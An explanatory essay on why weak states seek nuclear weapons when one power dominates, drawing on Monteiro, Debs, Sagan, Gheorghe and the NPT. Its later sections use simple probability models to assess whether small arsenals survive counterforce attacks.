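# Nuclear proliferation as weak states' answer to a dominant power

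## The basic terms of dominance and nuclear deterrence

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. Nine states have them today. *Durable institution under fire*, an article on the future of the main treaty against proliferation, cites a count of more than thirty states that have at some point explored the option. Scholars explain these decisions by factors such as fear of a neighbour, prestige and domestic politics. Another explanation starts from the global distribution of power. If one state is far stronger than all the rest, a weak state at odds with it cannot find an equally strong protector, and a nuclear arsenal may look like the only way to deter the strong state from attacking.

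People use this argument to explain North Korea's bomb, Iran's nuclear programme, and the lessons other governments drew from the fates of Iraq, Libya and Ukraine. The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 made the argument more pressing. It also bears on what weak states would do if a lead in artificial intelligence gave one country an advantage that no other could match. Several of its terms, especially "hegemony", have looser meanings in everyday use than they have here.

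### Unipolarity, hegemony and empire

Political scientists sort international systems by their number of great powers, or "poles". Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) counts several great powers up to 1945 (multipolarity), two from 1946 to 1989 (bipolarity) and only the United States since 1990 (unipolarity). When Monteiro wrote, the United States accounted for close to half of the world's military spending and had a larger ocean-going navy than all other countries combined.

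A unipolar system consists of many legally equal states, whereas in an empire a centre rules over other societies and plays them off against each other. Weaker states in a unipolar system keep considerable freedom, because the strongest state, or "unipole", cannot be in control everywhere and often cares less about a given issue than the locals do. If the unipole became powerful enough to control the external behaviour of every other state, Monteiro would call it a hegemon, and he says his theory would no longer apply. The United States has never been a global hegemon in this strict sense. North Korea and Iran, for example, have for decades pursued foreign policies that Washington opposes.

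Unipolarity also requires that the strongest state have no competitor, which rules out some famous cases of dominance. Napoleon's France dominated continental Europe but could not match the British navy. The United States after 1945 faced a Soviet army that was clearly superior on the Eurasian landmass. Monteiro concludes that the period since the Cold War is without precedent, so generalisations about unipolar systems can draw on only one case.

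Whether even that one still exists is in dispute. *Durable institution under fire* dates the start of an "emerging multipolarity" to somewhere between the late 2000s and the late 2010s, citing China's naval operations in the South China Sea and Russia's use of force in Georgia, Crimea and Syria. For a weak state, the number of poles matters mainly because it affects the chance that a strong state will defend it. A state that is not the world's only great power can still be far stronger than a particular opponent and face no one willing to fight on that opponent's behalf. "Dominant state" is the more general term for the strongest state that leaves open whether the system is unipolar or hegemonic.

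### Major and minor powers

Monteiro sorts all states other than the unipole into two groups by whether they can deter any state in the system, including the unipole. A major power has this ability. It may be unable to send armies across oceans, but it has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. A minor power lacks the means to deter the unipole, so its survival is not assured if the unipole turns against it.

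Monteiro's examples of major powers include every nuclear-armed state other than the United States. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in Asia, is therefore in the same group as China. Japan, one of the world's largest economies, is a minor power, as is Niue, a Pacific island state whose economy is smaller than Japan's by six orders of magnitude. Monteiro acknowledges that these groupings are odd but accepts them because he thinks the differences within each group matter little for his purposes. He argues that definitions are neither right nor wrong and should be judged by their usefulness.

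This classification is useful because it isolates what a weak state might gain from a bomb. North Korea's economy did not have to grow for the country to count as a major power. But by listing every nuclear-armed state as a major power, the classification assumes that even a small and primitive arsenal deters the United States. Whether it does depends on facts about the weapons and on how each side judges the risk.

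Most minor powers, Japan among them, get along with the dominant state, and many are its allies. Monteiro calls the few that refuse to accommodate it "recalcitrant" minor powers. They cannot deter the dominant state and have no great power to protect them, a condition he calls "extreme self-help".

### Threats and the forces behind them

Deterrence is a threat meant to prevent an action. China, for example, says its arsenal is meant to deter others from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against it. Compellence is a threat meant to force an action. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, for example, the United States gathered a coalition and obtained United Nations authority to use force unless Iraq withdrew by 15 January 1991. Iraq did not withdraw, and the coalition attacked on 17 January.

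Compellence is usually thought to be harder than deterrence. A government that gives in to a compellent threat has to give something up, often in public, whereas one that gives in to a deterrent threat only has to refrain from acting and can claim that it never meant to act. A threat meant to stop a state from starting a nuclear programme is deterrence, but it becomes compellence once the programme exists and the demand is to dismantle it. Weak states that seek nuclear weapons usually want them for deterrence, while a dominant state that presses them to give up a programme is practising compellence.

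A nuclear threat is weaker if the other side could destroy the weapons before they were fired. Strategists therefore ask whether a state has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack on them. Britain relies on missile submarines for this, because one at sea could retaliate even if an attacker hit every base in Britain. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that the one British missile submarine at sea at any given time carries about 40 warheads.

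Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them, to prevent or limit retaliation. Monteiro, citing earlier work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, wrote that the United States had a chance of carrying out a "splendid" first strike on Russia, one that would leave Russia with little or no ability to retaliate. Fear of such attacks shapes nuclear forces even in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda report that, according to the US Defense Department, China is building a system of satellites and radars that would let it launch its missiles before incoming ones could destroy them. Its satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

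The nine arsenals differ enormously in size. The table gives SIPRI's estimates for January 2026. The military stockpile consists of warheads available for use, and the total inventory also includes retired warheads not yet dismantled.

| State | First nuclear test | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 |
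| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none acknowledged | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **9,745** | **12,187** |

The Federation of American Scientists publishes the same total in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), but this is not independent confirmation, because largely the same people produced both estimates. They call several of the estimates highly uncertain. The American figure rests on numbers that the US government declassified as recently as 2024. For Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons, they infer about 90 warheads from the number of aircraft and missiles that could carry them and from American intelligence estimates, although Israel has made enough plutonium for 100 to 200. North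 Korea may have produced material for at least 90 warheads but has probably assembled fewer, perhaps 60. The United States therefore has roughly 60 times as many usable warheads as North Korea, though the North Korean count is uncertain enough to change that ratio considerably.

### The treaty bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* dates from 1968 and came into force in 1970. Its text, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) lists the five countries that qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire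 such weapons, and to let inspectors verify this. In exchange, they keep an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, with access to equipment and know-how, and every member undertakes to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament.

In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), its director, Karim Haggag, describes a "grand bargain" in which other states forgo the bomb if the nuclear-weapon states move towards giving it up. The duty to forgo weapons is specific and comes with inspections, while the duty to disarm is to "pursue negotiations in good faith", with no deadline. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent, including its division between the five states that may have the bomb and the rest, which may not. Their latest review conference, which ended on 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to close without an agreed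 final document.

The other four nuclear-armed states are outside the arrangement. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and the 1967 cut-off prevents them from joining now as nuclear-weapon states. North Korea joined and later announced that it was leaving.

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna linked to the United Nations, and their system of checks is called "safeguards". Each member without nuclear weapons signs what the IAEA likens to a contract not to use nuclear material for weapons. It declares its material and facilities, and inspectors check that nothing has gone missing. A state could still run a second programme that it never declares, a gap that an optional extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, is meant to narrow. The protocol gives the IAEA information on, and access to, the whole chain of nuclear work from uranium mines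 to waste sites, and lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice. As of 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of those also had an Additional Protocol (IAEA, 2025). The treaty does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, though according to the Arms Control Association all five have volunteered some civilian sites.

Safeguards work much like an audit. If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's governing board can report it, but other governments decide on any penalty. If a state keeps inspectors out, the agency can no longer vouch for it, which is a weaker finding than proof of a weapons programme. This happened with Iran. According to the IAEA (2026), the agency wrote to Tehran on 29 January 2026 that without declarations and access it could not conclude that Iran's declared material was still in peaceful use.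 Iran replied that military attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

Article X of the treaty also lets a member withdraw on three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. It must describe the events, but it alone decides whether they justify withdrawal. North Korea gave such notice on 12 March 1993. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011) records two stated reasons, the American–South Korean military exercise Team Spirit, which North Korea called a "nuclear war rehearsal", and the IAEA's demand for special inspections. North Korea suspended that withdrawal, announced a new one in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

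The exit clause matters more because much of the equipment for a civilian programme also serves a military one, so a state can come close to a bomb while it remains a member. Nuclear latency means having the material and skills to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one. The usual example is Japan, which has an advanced nuclear industry and a large stock of separated plutonium.

The best-known measure of how close a state is to a uranium weapon is the enrichment level, the share of the uranium that is the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent, and most power reactors use fuel of about 3 to 5 percent. Uranium is called "highly enriched" from 20 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. These percentages can mislead because most of the work of enrichment comes at the lower levels. A state that has reached 60 percent has already done nearly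 all of the work needed to reach 90. Ordinary power reactors don't use 60 percent uranium, so other governments tend to see a stock of it as preparation for a weapon, or at least as a bargaining chip. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, so a government can insist that its 60 percent uranium is lawful as long as it is under safeguards and for peaceful use, while its opponents argue over how many weeks it would need to enrich further. Iran and its opponents did this over the stock Iran had built up before the attacks on its nuclear sites.

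## Why a dominant state gives weak states a reason to want the bomb

Knowing how quickly a state could build a bomb does not explain why it would want to. Monteiro's explanation starts from the imbalance of power between states and draws on three other political scientists, Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Campbell Craig. It has five steps:

1. No government can be sure what the dominant state will want in future, and little restrains that state from acting on its wishes.
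2. No other great power exists that could protect a government at odds with it.
3. A weak state's conventional forces cannot deter it.
4. Nuclear weapons that would survive an attack can deter it.
5. Weak states that will not accommodate the dominant state therefore try to get nuclear weapons.

Waltz told an interviewer in 2011 that a country's only reliable way to deter a dominant power is to build its own nuclear force. Monteiro expects a weak state facing such a power to strengthen its conventional defences and look for irregular ways of fighting, but thinks it will most likely also try to get a bomb.

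This position, extreme self-help, combines four conditions: no authority stands above states, no state can be certain what others intend, the state in question is too weak to deter a great power, and it has no great power to ally with. Weak states in every period have faced the first three. Only the fourth is specific to a unipolar world, so the claim that dominance, rather than mere weakness, drives proliferation depends largely on it.

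### Whether the dominant state is really unrestrained

Monteiro says a unipole can defend the existing order in a region, try to change it in its own favour, or withdraw and let others fight over it. It can switch between these strategies because it has no rival to punish a bad choice. He says the United States mostly defended the existing order in the 1990s, then overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq after the attacks of September 2001. Waltz thought weaker states would worry about a dominant power's future behaviour even while it acted moderately.

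To support this, Monteiro notes that the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 percent, while the great powers together spent 18 percent of their years at war in the multipolar period and 16 percent in the bipolar one. Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, replied that this is a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". By most other measures, such as the number of wars or a person's chance of dying in one, he considers the years since 1990 the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century.

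Both can be right. The 59 percent figure covers one country over two decades, and Monteiro says the period is too short to test a theory of this kind. But a government that opposes Washington cares less about the global average than about how often the United States attacks states like itself.

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, raised a more awkward objection in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), a debate about Monteiro's later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*. He argued that a unipole is better able to attack small states but has less reason to. During the Cold War, a quarrel in any remote country could affect the contest between the superpowers. Without that contest, a hostile small state is only a small problem, and the dominant state can credibly promise to leave it alone. This seems right for many disputes, but it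 is less convincing once the small state has a nuclear programme, because the programme itself gives the dominant state a reason to fight.

### Whether weak states have no sponsor

After American-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." He thought the war would not have happened if the Soviet Union had still been Iraq's patron. Monteiro sees further evidence in NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Serbian leaders counted on Russia, which had thousands of nuclear weapons but could not or would not confront the alliance. Russia eventually pressed them to accept NATO's terms.

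Critics answer that patrons were unreliable during the Cold War too. Wohlforth points out that good security guarantees are hard to get under any distribution of power, so Monteiro needs to show that weak states did better when there were two or more great powers. Beckley adds that only some weak states received guarantees, and that most of those still developed or considered nuclear weapons because they feared their protector would abandon them.

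Three of the best-known arsenals support his argument. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) describes how China built its bomb in 1964 to meet an American threat after losing Soviet support, how Israel built one in the late 1960s after failing to get a firm American guarantee, and how France tested one in 1960, despite belonging to NATO, because it wanted more freedom from Washington. A state can therefore want the bomb badly without being in extreme self-help.

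Monteiro replies to Beckley that the difference is one of degree. When a weak state has no possible sponsor, it gains more security from a bomb, and the dominant state runs less risk in attacking it because the war cannot spread to another great power. This is plausible, but it shows only that dominance adds to a motive that weak states under threat already have, which is a smaller claim than the five steps suggest.

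Sponsors may also have returned. Soon after the Cold War, Waltz, Christopher Layne and John Mearsheimer all predicted that the world would quickly have several great powers again, according to *A subtle call to greatness*, an article on American policy towards the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 2015 debate, Layne argued that China was already a great power. Monteiro disagreed, because he defines a great power partly by its ability to sustain a long military operation outside its own region. He wrote that the United States did not have to worry much about what China would do when it decided to invade Afghanistan and Iraq.

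In practice, a weak state has to judge whether China or Russia would fight for it. In 2024 Russia signed a treaty with North Korea, which already had the bomb, and each promised military help if the other came under attack. Russia's 2025 treaty with Iran has no such promise, though Iran had no bomb and so had more need of a protector. Neither Russia nor China fought on Iran's side when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June.

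### Whether weak states lack other means, and who resists at all

The claim that only nuclear weapons can deter a dominant state has at least one partial exception. Debs and Monteiro argue that North Korea's ability to do great damage to South Korea with conventional weapons deterred an attack on the North's nuclear programme while it was still building a bomb. Jeffrey Taliaferro, another participant in the 2015 debate, complained more generally that Monteiro treats nuclear weapons as the only route to security. Monteiro answered that his definition requires only a plausible chance of avoiding defeat, and that he uses nuclear weapons as the simplest sign that a state has one. In any case, deterring an air raid on a reactor is easier than deterring an all-out attempt to overthrow a government. It is also disputed whether a small, primitive arsenal can deter an attempt of that kind.

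Few countries take the last step, from insecurity to a weapons programme. Most weak states accommodate the dominant state, as Monteiro accepts, because the large difference in power makes resistance look hopeless. He expects resistance mainly from the local rivals of the dominant state's allies. A dominant state manages a region by making alliances there, which leave out any state that has a quarrel with those allies. Governments in that position place little value on the existing peace and take risks that others would not. For example, Japan attacked the United States in 1941, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, even though all three knew they were weaker.

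Cuba and Venezuela are a problem for this account, since both defied Washington and neither built a bomb. Monteiro argues that a nuclear programme so close to the United States would provoke an attack before it succeeded. Taliaferro thought the theory also needed ideology and domestic politics to explain which states resist, and Monteiro agreed that he could not fully explain this.

Dominance also gives the dominant state's friends less reason to want the bomb. Monteiro quotes Robert Lieber's forecast that if the United States withdrew from Asia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would all have strong reasons to build nuclear weapons and could do so quickly. Monteiro concludes that withdrawal would weaken the motive that dominance creates but strengthen the motives that come from regional rivalries. The five steps therefore describe only the effect on opponents, and do not show that dominance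 increases the total number of states that want the bomb.

### Craig's nuclear peace and Monteiro's preventive war

Monteiro summarises Craig's 2009 article, *American Power Preponderance and the Nuclear Revolution*, as arguing that the incentives of a unipolar world will cause nuclear weapons to spread, and that such a world will be peaceful once they have. Jervis reached a similar conclusion with less confidence. He wrote that in a proliferated world the United States would still be the strongest state by most measures. But being the only great power would matter less, because the United States would be less able to coerce others and would have less need to defend friends who had their own deterrents.

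Monteiro's objection is that Craig leaves out how the world gets there. A state that starts a programme remains vulnerable until it has weapons that would survive an attack, and the dominant state has good reasons to act before then:

- A recalcitrant state with nuclear weapons is almost immune to coercion or overthrow, and the dominant state can hardly reverse that loss.
- A new arsenal can set off a regional arms race, which would force the dominant state to spend more or accept a smaller lead.
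- A newly secure opponent might become the start of a larger coalition.

The dominant state therefore demands that the programme stop. The weak state can resist, which will probably lead to a war it loses, or give in, which will certainly leave it defenceless. A deal would suit both sides better than a war, but the weak state cannot guarantee that it will never resume the programme, and the dominant state cannot guarantee that it will never attack a country that has disarmed. Monteiro thinks preventive war is the likely result because the weak state has no sponsor to make an attack more dangerous for the dominant state. Such a war gives other recalcitrant states more reason to arm, and if it ties down the dominant state's forces, it may also give those states time to do so.

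This is a better argument about the path to a nuclear peace than about the peace itself. Craig could be right that a world of many secure arsenals would be calm, even if there is no safe way to reach it. In 2015 Monteiro could name one war in a quarter of a century that his mechanism explained, the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is an obvious candidate for a second. Monteiro also said in 2015 that wars are too rare for anyone to compare with much confidence how prone different systems are to war.

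### Programmes before and after 1991

Beckley's bluntest objection is that no country has started a nuclear programme since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. He says all the recalcitrant states that Monteiro discusses began theirs during the Cold War. If dominance gives weak states a new reason to want the bomb, one might expect more programmes since the collapse.

*Nuclear Politics* covers 27 states that have pursued a nuclear programme with a military side. Ten of them built weapons. The table sorts all 27 by period.

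| | Up to 1990 | Since 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Began a programme | 26 states | 1: Syria |
| Built weapons | 8: United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa | 2: Pakistan, North Korea |
| Stopped without building any | 12: Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Italy, Japan, Romania, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, Taiwan, West Germany, Yugoslavia | 4: Algeria, Iraq, Libya, Syria |

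Iran is missing from the lower rows because it has neither built a weapon nor clearly given up the option. Several entries are matters of judgement. Brazil, Algeria and Iraq all stopped around 1990 or 1991, and Japan's "programme" hardly went beyond official studies. Pakistan probably had a usable weapon by 1990, but Debs and Monteiro place it after the Cold War because it did not test until 1998. The IAEA later concluded that the building Israel bombed in Syria in 2007 was very likely an undeclared reactor. If it was, Syria is an exception to Beckley's rule.

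However one settles these cases, the totals do not support the simple version of the argument. Eight states built the bomb in the 45 years to 1990, and two have done so in the 35 years since. But unipolarity cannot fully explain the slowdown. Six of the ten had their weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, so the pace had already fallen well before the Soviet Union collapsed.

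Monteiro replies to Beckley that by 1991 most of the states with a reason to seek the bomb had already started. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea all had active programmes, so the new conditions could only affect how hard they tried. The table partly supports this. Most of the countries that stopped during the Cold War were American allies or neutrals, while five of the states with programmes after 1991 (Iraq, Libya, Syria, North Korea and Iran) were opponents of the United States. Fewer states were seeking the bomb, and those that still were mostly fit Monteiro's theory. But all five except Syria began their programmes under bipolarity and also had local enemies, so this is only weak evidence that American dominance motivated them.

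### Willingness and opportunity

Alexandre Debs and Monteiro offered a better answer in a 2014 article, *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, and then in their book. A state acquires nuclear weapons only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if the security it would gain is worth more than the programme costs. It has the opportunity if its adversaries would lose more by fighting a preventive war than by letting it go ahead. In symbols:

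- willingness: *B* > *C*, where *B* is the security benefit of the bomb and *C* is the cost of the programme;
- opportunity: *W* > *L*, where *W* is what a preventive war would cost the adversary and *L* is what the adversary would lose if the state got the bomb.

Conventional weakness has opposite effects on these two conditions. The weaker a state is relative to its enemies, the more a bomb would improve its security, so *B* rises. But a weak state is also easier to attack, so *W* falls. The states that want the bomb most are therefore often the least able to get it. Dominance strengthens both effects by widening the gap in power. It may also raise *L*, because a state that can send forces anywhere has more freedom of action to lose.

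Bell (2023) describes the same advantage outside the military field. The United States could use its power, including its economic power and its lead in civilian nuclear energy, to change the incentives of states considering the bomb. That power also gave Washington more reason to stop them.

Debs and Monteiro find that states have met both conditions in two ways. Some faced a grave threat but were strong enough to deter a preventive attack. The Soviet Union in 1949 is the clearest example, since American officials had argued for striking first. Others faced a grave threat and had an ally they did not fully trust. Pakistan in the 1980s had some American protection, which helped shield its programme from attack, but doubted that the protection would last.

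An ally can therefore make proliferation either less or more likely. A weak state stops wanting a bomb if its ally is fully reliable. If the ally is only partly reliable, the state still wants one, and its enemies find it harder to attack. If China or Russia now offers weak states partial protection, proliferation may become more likely than if those states had no protection.

According to Debs and Monteiro, no weak state without a nuclear-armed protector has ever built a bomb. The dominant state seldom has to carry out its threats, they argue, because governments anticipate them and give up pursuing the bomb. They also admit that when the dominant state expects to lose little by attacking, it may do so on doubtful evidence, as the United States did in Iraq, which turned out to have no active nuclear programme.

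Debs and Monteiro's claim about weak states depends heavily on how one classifies North Korea. It was poor, isolated and far weaker than the United States, though they treat it as having an unreliable ally in China and enough conventional force to deter an attack by itself. Both descriptions are defensible, but if the ability to bombard one neighbouring country makes a state "strong", other poor states might qualify too. The claim that unspoken threats made governments give up seeking the bomb is also hard to check, since a government that stopped out of fear had good reason to give another explanation.

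### Suppliers

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains the same slowdown by who sells nuclear technology. Suppliers compete for customers, and buyers play them off against each other to get sensitive equipment. Some great powers act as "thwarters" that restrict sales and attach safeguards to them. Restricting sales is easiest with one great power and hardest with several, because rivals struggle to agree on restrictions. With two, the result depends on how intense their rivalry is.

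The history fits this fairly well. Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* divides the history into a competitive market from 1945 to 1974, a regulated one from 1975 to 1990, and a tightly controlled one from 1991 to 2014. China, India and Israel benefited from the early competition among suppliers, but Brazil and Iraq came later, when suppliers were acting together. Early (2020), reviewing the 2019 article, notes that it explains the change during the Cold War as well as the one after it. Debs and Monteiro's theory explains less about the first change.

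They have two objections to explanations based on supply. They doubt that supply tightened after 1991, given the Soviet collapse and the suspicion that Pakistan was selling equipment. They also think that a state in danger will pay almost any price for a bomb, so scarcity mainly makes programmes more expensive. The second objection is too strong. If a programme takes ten years longer, enemies have ten more years to attack it, and the government's own circumstances may change in that time. Restrictions on supply can therefore reduce a state's opportunity to build a bomb even if its demand for one never falls.

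The two theories differ more over the future. Gheorghe expects that if several great powers compete again, the nuclear market will loosen and proliferation will speed up. Debs and Monteiro think much depends on how reliable the new powers are as protectors. Neither theory implies that the end of dominance would make proliferation less likely simply by removing the motive that dominance created.

### Domestic politics and prestige

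The argument so far assumes that states build nuclear weapons for security. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, challenged that assumption in a 1996 article, *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, and set out three models. In the security model, states respond to foreign threats. In the domestic politics model, scientists, soldiers or politicians promote the bomb because it serves their own interests. In the norms model, governments build or renounce the bomb because of what it symbolises. It can symbolise modernity and independence or, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, outlaw status.

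Sagan discusses some of the same cases as Debs and Monteiro but explains them differently. He connects India's 1974 test with Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's political troubles at home, while they stress India's fear of China and its lack of dependable Soviet protection. He sees the French bomb largely as a symbol of national greatness, while they attribute it to France's wish for a foreign policy independent of the United States. The two explanations of the French bomb are hard to tell apart, because a government that wants independence for its own sake is pursuing something close to prestige.

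Brazil is a better test. It had uranium and a capable industry, wanted international prestige, and could produce weapons-grade material by the 1980s, but it had no serious enemy and never built a bomb. Its navy minister, Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, said that building one "would be stupid" because the country faced no threats. Debs and Monteiro conclude that no state has built the bomb without believing itself in serious danger, whatever its other motives.

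A necessary condition still leaves much to explain, since many threatened states never built a bomb. Etel Solingen argues that governments which depend on foreign trade and investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons, while those that favour self-sufficiency are more likely to want them. Debs and Monteiro object that Iraq and Libya had inward-looking governments and failed to get the bomb, but this objection is about which states succeed. On the question of which states try, Solingen's argument may help to fill the gap that Taliaferro found in Monteiro's theory. Governments that refuse to accommodate Washington often also keep their economies closed, so it is hard to tell whether they sought the bomb because the United States threatened them or because of the kind of government they were.

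## Whether a small arsenal cancels a large power gap

A government gains security from the bomb only if a few dozen weapons can deter a state that has thousands. Monteiro (2012), in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, argues that they can. In his account, a state once needed roughly matching forces to be safe from a stronger one, but with nuclear weapons it needs only the ability to inflict terrible damage in return, which even a state with negligible conventional forces can have. His premise is about "survivable" arsenals, but he concludes that any state with a nuclear arsenal has virtually guaranteed its survival. That conclusion therefore includes new and primitive arsenals, which are the least likely to survive an attack.

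His conclusion is also only about survival. People who say that a small arsenal "works" could mean any of these:

- it deters invasion, or an attempt to overthrow the government;
- it deters lesser attacks, such as an air raid or a blockade;
- it lets its owner force concessions from other states.

A rough calculation helps to keep these apart. Suppose an attacker would gain *G* from attacking and would suffer damage *D* if a nuclear weapon reached it. Let *q* be the chance that the owner decides to fire, and *p* the chance that at least one weapon arrives if it does. The attack is a bad bet if

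*q* × *p* × *D* > *G*.

If a president thinks that losing a city would be a hundred times worse than putting up with a hostile government, a 2 percent chance of losing one is enough to deter an invasion. So the threat of retaliation can deter an attacker that considers it unlikely but can't rule it out. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would see a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder.

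The three claims differ mostly in *q*. Leaders facing an invasion expect to lose power and perhaps their lives, so they have little to gain by holding fire. After an air raid they still hold power, and they would probably lose it if they replied with nuclear weapons. A threat meant to extort concessions is the hardest to make believable, because the government would have to start a nuclear war over something it has so far lived without.

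The stakes also usually favour the weak state, because its government is fighting for survival while the dominant state is typically pursuing a policy it could drop. But a leader who could retire safely abroad has something left to lose, which lowers *q*. If the dominant state comes to believe that a nuclear attack is coming anyway, the inequality above no longer describes its choice, because it will compare the risk of striking now with the risk of waiting.

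### The chance that one weapon gets through

A "minimum deterrent" is a force just large enough to make retaliation likely. China relied on one for decades, with only about 20 missiles that could reach the mainland United States.

To do any damage, a weapon has to survive the enemy's attack, launch properly and get past the enemy's defences. Let *s* be the chance that a given weapon does all of this. If the owner has *n* weapons and the fate of each is independent of the others, the chance that none arrives is (1 − *s*)ⁿ, so

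*p* = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

| Chance that a given weapon arrives (*s*) | At least one of 10 arrives | At least one of 50 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99% |

A value of 10 percent for *s* is fairly easy to reach. If a fifth of the weapons survive, 80 percent of those launch properly and 60 percent of those get through, *s* is 9.6 percent. At that rate, an attacker that destroyed four-fifths of a 50-weapon arsenal on the ground would still almost certainly suffer at least one nuclear explosion. At 2 percent, one weapon in 50 gets through on average, but there is a 36 percent chance that none does, and a leader already determined to fight might accept those odds. The table also suggests why a government might keep building after its first ten weapons, especially if it doubts how well they are protected.

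The weak point of this calculation is the assumption of independence. Every weapon in a small arsenal probably waits for an order from the same leader, sent over the same few communication links. If the attacker kills the leader or cuts the links, none of the weapons may launch, however many survive. If *f* is the chance of such a common failure, the formula becomes

*p* = (1 − *f*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ], where *s* now assumes that the common failure has not happened.

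If a state has 50 weapons and each has an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. If there is also a 50 percent chance that a single failure disables the whole arsenal, that figure falls to about 50 percent, and another thousand weapons would not raise it above 50 percent.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the launch order has a 10 percent chance of getting out, and that every weapon arrives if it does. Each weapon still has a 10 percent chance of arriving, as in the bottom row of the table. But the chance that at least one arrives is now also 10 percent, whether the state has ten weapons or fifty.

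Loss of command is the most worrying common failure, but not the only one. All missiles of one type may share a design flaw or a sabotaged part, and a missile defence that can stop one of them can probably stop others like it. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that better accuracy and sensing have made arsenals, and especially their nuclear command, control and communications systems (NC3), less survivable. However, the attacker doesn't know *f* either, and might lose a city because it missed a backup transmitter or a standing order to fire.

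### Whether an attacker can find and destroy the weapons

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known argument that *s* is falling. States have protected their weapons by hardening them (putting missiles in reinforced silos), by concealing them, and by having many. Using unclassified models and map-based analysis, the paper argues that better accuracy is defeating hardening and better sensors are defeating concealment, while states have cut their arsenals since the Cold War.

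The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary that the two wrote of their own article, puts the chance that one American submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent in 2017. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains two further effects of greater accuracy. In the past, a warhead that missed could explode near the silo and wreck the next incoming warhead, a problem known as "fratricide". If no warhead misses, an attacker can aim several at one silo to make up for those that break down in flight. Accurate warheads can also be smaller and explode high enough to avoid fallout, which means far fewer civilian deaths and perhaps less reluctance to strike.

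If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, firing one at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact, and firing two at each would leave about two. Even with three each, or 600 warheads in all, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least one silo survived. Against ten silos, three warheads each would reduce that chance to about 1 percent and would take only 30 warheads. These figures assume that the warheads fail independently, which would not hold if the attacker's missiles shared a fault. On these figures, the same accuracy is much more dangerous to a small arsenal. Lieber and Press likewise expect the strongest countries to keep their deterrents safe while weaker ones struggle.

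North Korea puts many of its missiles on mobile launchers, so an attacker's main problem is finding them. The American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding mobile launchers in Iraq in 1991. To see how much has changed, Lieber and Press mapped how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could cover, and concluded that the launchers could be detected and then destroyed. Ludvik thinks readers could overestimate this vulnerability, and points to a footnote in which Lieber and Press admit that the result does not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

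That limit does not help North Korea. A more useful objection is that an attacker who has a road covered must still tell a launcher from other large vehicles, and then hit it before it moves or drives into a tunnel. Automated analysis may make both steps faster, but the attacker has to succeed against nearly every launcher, including those that stay hidden in tunnels until after the first strike.

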